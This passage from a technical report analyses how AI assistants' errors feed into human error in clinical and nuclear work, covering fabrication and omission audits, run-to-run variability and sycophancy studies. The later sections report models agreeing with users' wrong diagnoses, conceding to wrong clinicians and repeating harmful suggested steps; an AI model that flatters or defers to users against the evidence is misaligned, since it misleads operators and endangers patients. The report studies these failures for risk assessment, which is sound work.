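| Outdated procedure | A step that the latest revision changed | Either | The revision number |
| Overstated certainty | One cause stated as fact when two fit the readings | Omission of a further check, then possibly commission | A conflicting reading or the source's own wording |

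Auditors often classify a model's errors as "omissions" or "commissions", but the error a reader makes as a result can be of the other type. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports 46 errors in 2,160 recorded items and classes 36 of them as commissions. In one, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. This was a commission error by the scribe, but it would lead a clinician who relied on the record to omit a precaution.

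An answer can agree with its source and still be wrong for the context. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an audit of 1,469 responses in African primary care, found fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4%. Some responses misinterpreted a measurement, such as by flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, which is at an altitude of about 1,800 meters. A textbook threshold might well support that warning, so a clinician would have to consider the altitude to catch the error.

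Invented values are a problem because they look like real ones. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a nursing tool in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to confirm each note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so they had the software display the recorded vital signs directly. An analyst could then remove that error from the event tree, which is better than estimating how often nurses would catch it.

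A second model may help with some of the seven types more than others. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (2026) tested language models as judges of surgical plans. The models were good at detecting missing steps but often approved steps in the wrong order, including a leak test in which the dye would have escaped before the surgeon sealed the segment.

Overstated certainty can accompany any of the other errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes examples of treatment advice that contradicts the medical evidence but cites established knowledge or guideline consensus. This gives readers less reason to look for the cue that would expose the mistake.

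### Medication reviews in NHS primary care

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a model's advice goes wrong. The researchers selected 300 patients from the records of about 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, England. One hundred had triggered an indicator of unsafe prescribing, and another 100 were similar patients who had not. The last 100 came from the wider group without a trigger, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 cases, mostly for poor data, leaving 277.

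The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each patient's coded record, listed any safety issues and proposed an intervention. It had no access to drug references or free-text notes. One experienced clinician, who could see the model's output throughout, then marked every issue and intervention as right or wrong and added any issues the model had missed.

The model was good at detecting whether a patient had a problem, but much worse at identifying the issues and proposing interventions. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. It identified every issue correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully correct intervention for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly didn't flag, its output was entirely right for 130 of 277 patients, or 47%.

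The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types. The last column relates these types to the seven kinds of output error.

| Failure | Cases | Example | Closest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was lacking | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist | Overstated certainty |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old | Wrong context |
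| Misunderstanding of how UK care works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate | Wrong context |
| Factual errors | 25 | Describing a brand of angina drug as an opioid | Fabricated fact or wrong value |
| Unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before discussing an alternative | Wrong step order or omission |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so giving the model a drug reference would have prevented relatively few of them. The ramipril patient needed 3.75 mg a day, which no single tablet provides. The prompt already included the information that doctors commonly combine prescriptions to reach a dose. It also included an instruction to act decisively, which Normand and colleagues accept may have contributed to the overconfidence.

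A clinician also judged what would happen if someone followed the bad advice without review. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, a recommendation to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm.

The rate of wrong advice depends on what counts as wrong. It is 53% if any defect counts, but about 5% of patients if only errors likely to cause moderate or severe harm count. Using the first figure to model serious injuries would overestimate the rate about tenfold. Neither figure applies to ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately chose many complicated patients.

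They also ran the model ten times on each patient's record and reported the variation for 190 patients. An automated judge scored each output from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings. For the same patient, the standard deviation of the scores across runs averaged 0.19, and the gap between the best and worst scores averaged 0.55. The standard deviation was below 0.1 for only 27 of the 190 patients. When the judge scored the same outputs repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 0.04, so most of the variation came from the model.

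The model's decision to flag a patient was more stable, at least when it had already flagged that patient once, as it did so again in 96.4% of later runs. When it had found nothing, only 62.9% of later runs also found nothing, so a doctor who repeated the review would have had more than a one-in-three chance of getting a warning.

These runs also reveal a weakness in the expert review. If the output on the screen had not influenced the clinician's verdict, a fresh run should have matched that verdict about as often as the original did. The original matched it on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of cases, but the researchers calculate that fresh runs would match it in only 87.8%. They attribute the difference to anchoring, the influence of an answer that someone has already seen. The 47% is therefore probably too generous, and it can't be compared with a second opinion because there was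 only one reviewer.

### Fabrications and omissions graded by severity

Severity grades matter more when an audit covers omissions, because much of what a model leaves out is trivial. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from 25 medical consultations under 18 set-ups, giving 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

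| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a fabrication was more likely than an omission to be major. But major omissions were more than three times as common per note as major fabrications, and an analyst needs the number per note for a risk model. The counts also depended strongly on the set-up. A set-up that first broke the transcript into separate facts produced 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, while the best two set-ups produced three major fabrications and ten major omissions in 50 notes. An error rate therefore applies to a model together with its prompt and surrounding software, and an analyst can't use it for another product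 just because that product uses the same model.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, graded 356 AI-written notes of their own clinic visits. Omissions affected 18% of the notes and fabrications 11.5%, but the physicians gave the two highest severity grades to nine fabrications and only seven omissions. One of the nine fabrications was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. The physicians did not have to compare the notes with transcripts, and someone grading from memory may well notice an invented instruction more readily than a missing one.

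Omissions are also the most common type of severe error in clinical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four medical tools with retrieval on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, so a competent doctor would probably have filled some of the gaps. Even so, Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to someone who trusts it.

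### What a quotation can reveal

Developers can build a quotation from the source into an answer as a cue. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Another model wrote the questions. Each tested model received relevant guideline sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that each quotation was genuine, and a language model judged whether it supported the entire claim. This judge agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

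Most models quoted accurately but incompletely. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5.4's figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Most claims without full support included details that the quotation didn't contain. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, and its quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week. In a few other claims, models changed "should" to "must" or extended advice for diabetic patients to everyone.

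Many of the missing details were in the guideline sections that the models had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections again for evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The lower figure is therefore closer to the share of claims that a clinician could verify from the quotation alone, and is a poor estimate of how often the model is right.

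Quotations are most useful for catching fabricated facts, wrong values and overstated certainty, because the reader can compare the claim with the source. They are much less useful for catching advice meant for the wrong context, because the source may support the claim. A genuine quotation from an outdated guideline can also support a wrong claim. If the assistant omits something, there is no claim to attach a quotation to.

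### From a missing step to a damaged pump

Missing steps are common in model-written procedures. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 7,000 everyday procedures and looked for failures serious enough to keep someone from reaching the goal. One model, explaining how to sell a share of an apartment, left out the required 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond. Models consistently did worse on procedures with more steps. In early trials, many human checkers overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly.

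Suppose that a plant has lost its main feedwater and has one auxiliary pump available. In this invented example, the written line-up procedure has four steps:

1. Confirm that the suction valve from the storage tank is open.
2. Confirm that the minimum-flow valve is open.
3. Start the pump.
4. Open the discharge valve.

An operator asks how to line up the auxiliary feedwater pump, and the assistant gives steps 2 to 4 correctly and in order but omits step 1. A technician had left the suction valve closed after recent maintenance, so when the operator starts the pump, it runs dry and fails within minutes. The human failure event is that the crew fails to establish auxiliary feedwater in time.

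The assistant's omission led to a commission error, because the operator's action destroyed the only available pump. In IDHEAS-ECA, this is a failure of understanding, since the operator carried out the steps properly but wrongly believed the line-up was complete. The written procedure, the valve's position light and a low suction pressure could all have revealed the problem. Asking the assistant "Is that everything?" would have been a weaker check, because models tend to agree with what a user suggests.

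An analyst could estimate the contribution of this error from four probabilities, all invented here. The assistant leaves out the first step in 4% of its answers, and the valve is closed on 5% of the occasions when the crew needs the pump. In half of those cases, the operator starts the pump without checking the line-up elsewhere. The crew then fails to notice the low suction pressure and stop the pump in time in 40%:

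0.04 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0004

If the plant normally kept the valve closed on standby, the second probability would be 1 and the result would be 0.008, twenty times higher, although operators would then be more likely to remember the step. The assistant would score 96% on this question in an accuracy test at either plant.

The multiplication also assumes that the assistant's error and the closed valve are unrelated. Operators may be more likely to ask for help after unusual maintenance, which is also when someone is most likely to have left a valve in the wrong position. In that case, the 5% is too low for the times when operators consult the assistant.

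## Repeated-run tests and the stability of error estimates

In the pump example, the assistant leaves out the first step in 4% of its answers. This could mean that one in 25 wordings of the question always produces the faulty answer, or that any operator who asks has a 4% chance of getting it. A test that asks each question once can't distinguish these cases. Researchers can distinguish them by sending the model exactly the same input several times and comparing the answers.

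### Why an identical question can get a different answer

The most obvious cause is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer-service agent with four possible next steps. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order and a 20% chance of escalating the case. The chance of a lookup rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. A single different token can also change everything after it.

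A temperature of zero should give the same answer every time, but on hosted services it often doesn't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The rounding differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close.

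In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation between responses to identical requests to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The same batch gives the same results, but an operator can't control who else is using the service. In the paper's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions. When the software kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical.

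*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses can also change with the number and version of the graphics processors running the model. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) measured run-to-run variability on a hosted service while testing models that remove identifying details from hospital notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero, processed the same ten notes five times. Its F1 score, which combines missed details and needless removals, ranged only from 0.905 to 0.910. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked Sonnet's output, the range widened to 0.890–0.942. The paper attributes the variation to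 rounding, routing between different hardware, and early differences that grow over a long output. But Opus 4.8 doesn't accept a temperature setting on this service, so ordinary sampling may explain part of the wider range.

An assistant that uses retrieval or live plant data can also receive different documents or readings on a repeated run. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, the model is no longer answering the same input. A repeat test therefore has to save everything the model received, including the operator's earlier messages.

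### Different words and different actions

Many of these differences have no effect on what an operator does. "Close valve 14B" and "Shut 14B" lead to the same action. "Close valve 14A" leads to a different one, although it differs from the first instruction by one character.

Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five small models 100 consumer-health questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76% to 99% of the answers were distinct, even ignoring capitals and punctuation. The meaning changed much less, with an automated measure of similarity in meaning averaging 0.94 to 0.97 between runs, where 1 is a perfect match.

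Buskila warns that this similarity measure rarely gives low values, and other results in the paper show that it barely distinguishes better answers from worse ones. When the same kind of measure compared the models' answers with reference answers, every model scored between 0.84 and 0.85, while a grading model's average marks for correctness and safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Two answers could score 0.95 for similarity and still recommend different doses. The results are fairly good evidence that most variation is rewording, but they don't show how often the advice changes.

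Researchers have to compare actions to find that rate. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Patient, Different Order*, using agents that read simulated patient records and write orders for tests, drugs and referrals. They ran each of 50 tasks five times with each of two small models at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. The table shows the number of tasks on which the five runs differed.

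| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order in at least one run | Any difference in the orders | Order missing from some runs | Different clinical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 |

The broadest count includes trivial differences, such as "orthopaedic" and "orthopedic" in the label of the same referral. It also includes orders sent to the wrong address on the record server, which are far from trivial. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent identical orders to the two addresses the agents had used, the server created one and rejected the other. The benchmark had returned success to the agents for both addresses.

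The narrower counts are more useful for an error analysis. The right decision on each task was the same in all five runs, even when it was to order nothing, so if an order appeared in only some runs, at least one run was wrong. The runs could differ greatly in clinical content. In one task involving magnesium, one run ordered a gram of the drug and another only recorded an observation.

The benchmark's pass-or-fail grade did not capture much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks where the Llama model's orders differed across the five runs at the higher temperature, every run received the same grade, almost always a fail. A risk analyst would need to know whether an order was missing or wrong.

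These rates probably don't apply to a modern hospital assistant, because both models had fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in a compressed form. No task that passed all five runs had orders that differed in substance between runs. The study therefore shows that weak agents can fail in different ways on the same input, but not that a capable agent's correct advice is unstable.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested rounding effects separately from sampling. At temperature zero, with one request at a time, 20 repeats of each prompt gave identical text. When other requests shared the server, four of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting produced more than one answer. One emergency prompt produced three versions, but all recommended the same action. With sampling on, open-ended prompts gave 14 to 20 different answers in 20 runs. A request to read a laboratory value from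 a note gave one version with one model and three with the other. Looking up a setpoint may therefore be much more repeatable than asking for a diagnosis, though a repeatable value can still be wrong.

### Consistency compared with physicians

Human advice also varies, so a model's variation should be compared with that of people. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 American physicians had answered in 2017. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening with two hypothetical patients. The median standard deviation of the models' ratings was 0.40 to 0.55, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians.

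The models were clearly more uniform, but their inputs varied because each run described a different simulated physician, with a different age, sex and type of practice. The human figure measures disagreement among 137 people, not how often one physician would change their mind. A model with no variation between runs would also reproduce any bias every time. On lifestyle advice that divided the physicians, 38% of them gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians.

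Uniform answers also make second opinions less useful, because clinicians who consult the same assistant can share its blind spots. Analysts therefore shouldn't multiply the clinicians' error probabilities as though they were independent.

### Two assistants that are each wrong 10% of the time

The distinction between stable and random errors has a simple mathematical form. Let p_i be the probability that an assistant answers question i wrongly. The between-question variance, σ_b², is the variance of p_i across questions. The within-question variance, σ_w², is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). If a test asks n questions r times each, and the questions and runs are independent, the variance of the estimated error rate is:

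Var = (σ_b² + σ_w² / r) / n

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction variance, which comes from differences between runs on the same question. More runs reduce only the prediction variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which questions range evenly from those a model always gets right to those it always gets wrong. In this example, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs halve it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

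Two imaginary assistants are each wrong 10% of the time. The consistent one always fails the same 10% of questions, while the erratic one has a 10% chance of failing any question. For simplicity, each question has only one possible wrong answer.

| | Consistent assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Between-question variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Within-question variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Standard error, 100 questions asked once | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
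| Standard error, 100 questions asked ten times | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Chance that a second answer differs from a wrong first answer | 0% | 90% |
| Error rate if the operator takes the majority of three answers | 10% | 2.8% |

The two assistants look the same when each question is asked only once. When each question is asked ten times, the consistent assistant is wrong every time on some questions and never wrong on the rest. The erratic assistant gives at least one wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions, usually only one or two out of ten.

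Re-asking helps the operator only when the assistant's errors vary between runs. Even then, the operator can't tell from two conflicting answers which is wrong, and needs a third answer or, better, an independent source. Real assistants probably make some errors that vary and some that repeat. The NHS medication reviews, for example, varied widely in quality between runs on the same patient, but a model that has learned a drug rule wrongly may make the same error every time.

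An analyst could easily misreport the results in the table by treating 100 questions asked ten times each as 1,000 independent answers. That gives a standard error of 0.9 points for either assistant, but the true figure for the consistent assistant is more than three times as large.

### One recorded answer in a simulator study

Researchers may record one answer from the assistant for each simulator scenario so that every crew sees the same advice. This makes crews easier to compare, but it can badly distort the estimate of human error probability (HEP).

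Suppose the assistant gives wrong advice in one out of ten runs of a scenario. As in the earlier event tree, operators follow 35% of wrong answers and err 0.5% of the time when the advice is right. The HEP is then 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.005, or about 0.04. If the recorded answer happens to be right, the study's estimate will be about 0.005, which is eight times too low. If the answer is wrong, the estimate will be about 0.35, nearly nine times too high. Testing more crews makes either estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.04.

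One solution is to sample the advice before bringing in any crews. An analyst could generate 50 answers for each scenario and sort them by the action they recommend. Each group's share of the answers estimates how often that kind of advice occurs, although measuring rare errors takes far larger samples. Crews would then see an example of each important kind, and the analyst would weight their error rate for each kind by how often it occurs. This is a good use of repeated runs because simulator scenarios cost much more than model answers. If new scenarios cost no more than new runs, adding scenarios would be the better choice under the variance formula.

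The other solution is to keep the advice constant, so that operators on shift receive the answer that the crews saw. A plant could store reviewed answers to expected questions, or run its own copy of a model with fixed software, settings and documents. A fixed seed makes the model's random draws repeat, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that answers could still vary when requests shared a server. A hosted model is harder to keep constant because, as Palacios and colleagues point out, its provider can update it without changing its name.

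Fixing the advice, so that the same question always gets the same answer, turns random errors into consistent ones. Reviewers can then find and correct errors before an operator sees them, but asking the question again will no longer expose any that the reviewers miss. An operator who words the question differently may also get an answer that nobody has reviewed. Fixed advice therefore suits a short list of predictable questions much better than open conversation during an unusual accident.

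### Flagging doubtful answers in nuclear work

The software or the operator could treat disagreement among an assistant's answers as a warning. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) suggest this for the nuclear industry in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, as a method that needs no access to the model's internal workings. They asked Idaho National Laboratory's assistant, AiVA, three questions, each worded three ways, and calculated the cosine similarity of the answers, which in its basic form compares how often each word appears.

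The first question was about trash racks, the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. The answers agreed, with similarities of 85% to 88%. The second was about the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. The answers were 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all reasonable at room temperature. The similarity scores for the second question were misleading. Two answers scored 95% because they differed only in the number, the one detail that mattered. The third, longer answer scored about 63% against the others because it added advice to check a data sheet.

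None of these answers mentioned that stiffness depends on temperature, though Lybeck and colleagues cite a value of only 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F. AiVA named temperature when they asked what mattered most in determining the value, so a well-chosen follow-up question revealed more than the repeated answers did.

The third question was about how stress affects the time control-room actions take. All three answers said that stress slows operators down. They left out that some acute stress makes people faster but more prone to error, which an analyst estimating an HEP would need to know. The similarities of 77% to 79% were lower than for the trash racks, but an analyst could not tell from them what was missing.

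Lybeck and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confidently wrong and that cosine similarity ignores meaning. For example, "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog" score as highly similar. The researchers also asked the three versions of each question in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Asking each version in a separate conversation would be a better test. For plant advice, software could compare the recommended valve, value or action instead of counting words. Buskila mentions a more general method, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

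Three questions are too few to establish how well such a flag works. Evaluating it, like evaluating an alarm, requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time. Half of its errors come from questions it always gets wrong, and the other half occur at random on the remaining questions. If the software asks every question twice and flags disagreements, it will flag 47% of wrong first answers and 5% of right ones. When the two answers agree, they will be wrong about 6% of the time.

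The benefit then depends on how operators treat unflagged answers. Suppose that without a flag system they follow 35% of wrong answers, and that with one they catch every flagged error. They would still follow more wrong answers than before if they accepted over two thirds of the unflagged errors because the two answers agreed.

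## Tests of agreement with an operator's mistaken hypothesis

An operator who asks an assistant about a fault often already has an explanation in mind and may include it in the question. If the explanation is wrong, the assistant can challenge it or agree with it, and agreement may make the operator more confident in the mistake. This differs from wrong advice that originates with the assistant.

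### Fixation at Three Mile Island

Diagnostic fixation means holding to a first diagnosis despite evidence against it. The crew at Three Mile Island did this in 1979, while coolant escaped through the stuck relief valve. Idaho National Laboratory's slide set *Nuclear Power Fundamentals* lists some of the evidence that the crew explained away. High temperatures downstream of the valve indicated a loss of coolant, but the valve had leaked for a long time, so the operators blamed the usual leak. They attributed many other signs, including high radiation readings and high pressure in the containment building, to a leak from the reactor's coolant into the steam side of the plant.

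The loss of coolant ended when a new shift supervisor arrived. According to Chemical Processing's *Fixing Fixation Problems in the Chemical Industry*, he told the crew to close the block valve, which isolates the relief valve. They said that wasn't the problem, but he made them close it anyway.

Analysts often count a second opinion as a chance to recover from an error. If a crew misdiagnoses a fault once in 100 demands and a newcomer would correct half of those errors, the probability of an uncorrected misdiagnosis falls from 0.01 to 0.005. This assumes that the newcomer is reasonably independent. The supervisor at Three Mile Island had not spent hours with the crew's explanation, and he didn't give way when they objected. An assistant can lose this independence by building the operator's explanation into its own analysis or by dropping a correct answer under pressure.

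### Assistants that have seen the operator's diagnosis

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view, whether or not that view is right, and it can be hard to detect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 70 American physicians and a customized GPT-4. Some physicians saw the assistant's analysis before giving their own. The others worked alone first, then pasted the case and their answers into the assistant. Its instructions were to analyze the case independently before considering those answers.

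In a sample of 58 cases, the assistant's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the assistant had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Nearly all the physicians in both groups (96% and 97%) said the assistant's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list.

Overlap between a model's answer and a physician's does no harm if the physician is right. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records. Each model analyzed every case without a clinician's input, then with a clinician's list of diagnoses that included the correct one, and then with the same list minus the correct one. The complete list raised the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage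 points on average, though some of this gain probably came from copying the list. The incomplete list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

The incomplete list came with potentially harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose. Of the steps that reviewers had rated as potentially causing severe harm, GPT-4o repeated 90% at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 38%. A model can therefore keep the right diagnosis on its list and still repeat a dangerous step.

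### Models under pressure to change a diagnosis

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases while another model played the patient. After the first answer, the patient insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The study varied how wrong this diagnosis was, from a close alternative to an invented disease.

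When the belief was wrong but close to the truth, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis 32.1% of the time. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so 10.7% and 15.7% of the time. Most models were less likely to accept a belief that was further from the truth, but Gemma 3 27B accepted an invented disease in half of its conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted one.

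Counting only the cases where a model adopts the patient's belief understates the problem, because a model can also switch to a third diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations about a close alternative, far more often than it adopted the patient's belief. When mild doubt was expressed without suggesting another diagnosis, the leading diagnosis changed 65% of the time on average. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to test an answer, since a model may abandon a correct diagnosis just because the user questioned it.

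Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated a patient who preferred a wrong diagnosis and emphasized the facts that fitted it, but still mentioned those that didn't. The six models tested had only the patient's account, not the original case. Their accuracy on 1,273 exam questions was 7 to 39 percentage points lower than in consultations without this bias. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the smallest drop, from 72.8% to 65.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest, from 64% to 25%, which is the score expected from guessing among four options.

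This resembles an operator who is convinced that a pump has failed and describes its readings at length. However, the models were old, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how current assistants would perform. Zuo and colleagues also see conformity in the models' errors, because more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's preferred answer. But each question had only three wrong options, so random errors would match that answer about a third of the time, which makes the fall in accuracy much better evidence of conformity.

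Both studies tested models with simulated patients, not operators. A trained operator's hypothesis is more likely to be right than a patient's, so it is more reasonable for a model to give it weight. Manoranjan and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning modes.

### How much confidence agreement justifies

Agreement is evidence only if the assistant agrees more often with right hypotheses than with wrong ones. Let p be the operator's initial confidence, a the rate at which the assistant endorses right hypotheses, and b the rate at which it endorses wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator is right, given that the assistant agrees, is:

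P(right | agreement) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose, using invented rates, that an operator is 80% sure that a feed pump has failed. In 100 such situations, the operator is right in 80 and wrong in 20. An assistant that endorses 95% of right hypotheses and 10% of wrong ones agrees with the operator in 76 + 2 = 78 situations, and the operator is right in 76 of those, or 97%. If the assistant endorses 40% of wrong hypotheses instead, it agrees in 76 + 8 = 84 situations, and the operator is right in 76 of those, or 90%.

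| Endorses right hypotheses | Endorses wrong hypotheses | Justified confidence after agreement | Justified confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 97% | 18% |
| 95% | 40% | 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

An operator who mistakes the assistant in the middle row for the one in the top row will be 97% sure of a diagnosis the assistant agrees with, when only 90% is justified. The chance that the diagnosis is wrong is nearly 10%, almost four times what the operator believes. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the difference between the two assistants, because b can only be measured with questions that contain a wrong hypothesis.

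Lopez and colleagues measured something similar by having a simulated clinician argue with each model about a diagnosis. The model chose a diagnosis first. If it was wrong, the clinician argued for the right one, and if it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The rates at which the model conceded in these two cases are the two reliance rates from the standard experiment, except that here the clinician gives the advice and the model decides whether to accept it. The last column, calculated from their results, is the factor by which a model's concession should multiply the odds that the clinician is right.

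| Model | Gave way to a right clinician | Gave way to a wrong clinician | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 4 |

When GPT-4o concedes an argument, that is therefore almost no evidence that the operator is right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely concedes, so its concessions are stronger evidence, but it also rejects most valid corrections. GPT-5 without reasoning conceded to wrong arguments more often when they included supporting reasons than when they were bare assertions (45.7% against 16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 conceded less often when reasons were included (42.9% against 73.9%), so no single rule for phrasing a challenge would suit both models.

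An assistant can also raise confidence using only true statements. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who states a hypothesis and gets back examples that would be typical if it were true. The user takes them for ordinary evidence and updates correctly. With d₀ for what the user knew beforehand and d₁ for the assistant's example, the average result for any hypothesis h is:

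E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, then, the exchange brings users no closer to the truth, but it makes each user more confident in the hypothesis they stated. If 80 of 100 operators start with the right hypothesis and 20 with a wrong one, the split stays about the same and both groups grow more confident.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 online participants to find the rule behind number sequences starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 learns very little, because the example fits both the guess and the actual rule. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the sequences were random even numbers chosen without regard to the person's guess. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

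### How people respond to confirmation

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 laypeople, who each diagnosed eight short cases and heard a scripted AI recommendation after each diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation contradicted it and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence, on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.96 after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They also decided faster after agreement, taking 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 after contradiction. A human-like voice and a machine-like one had much the same effect.

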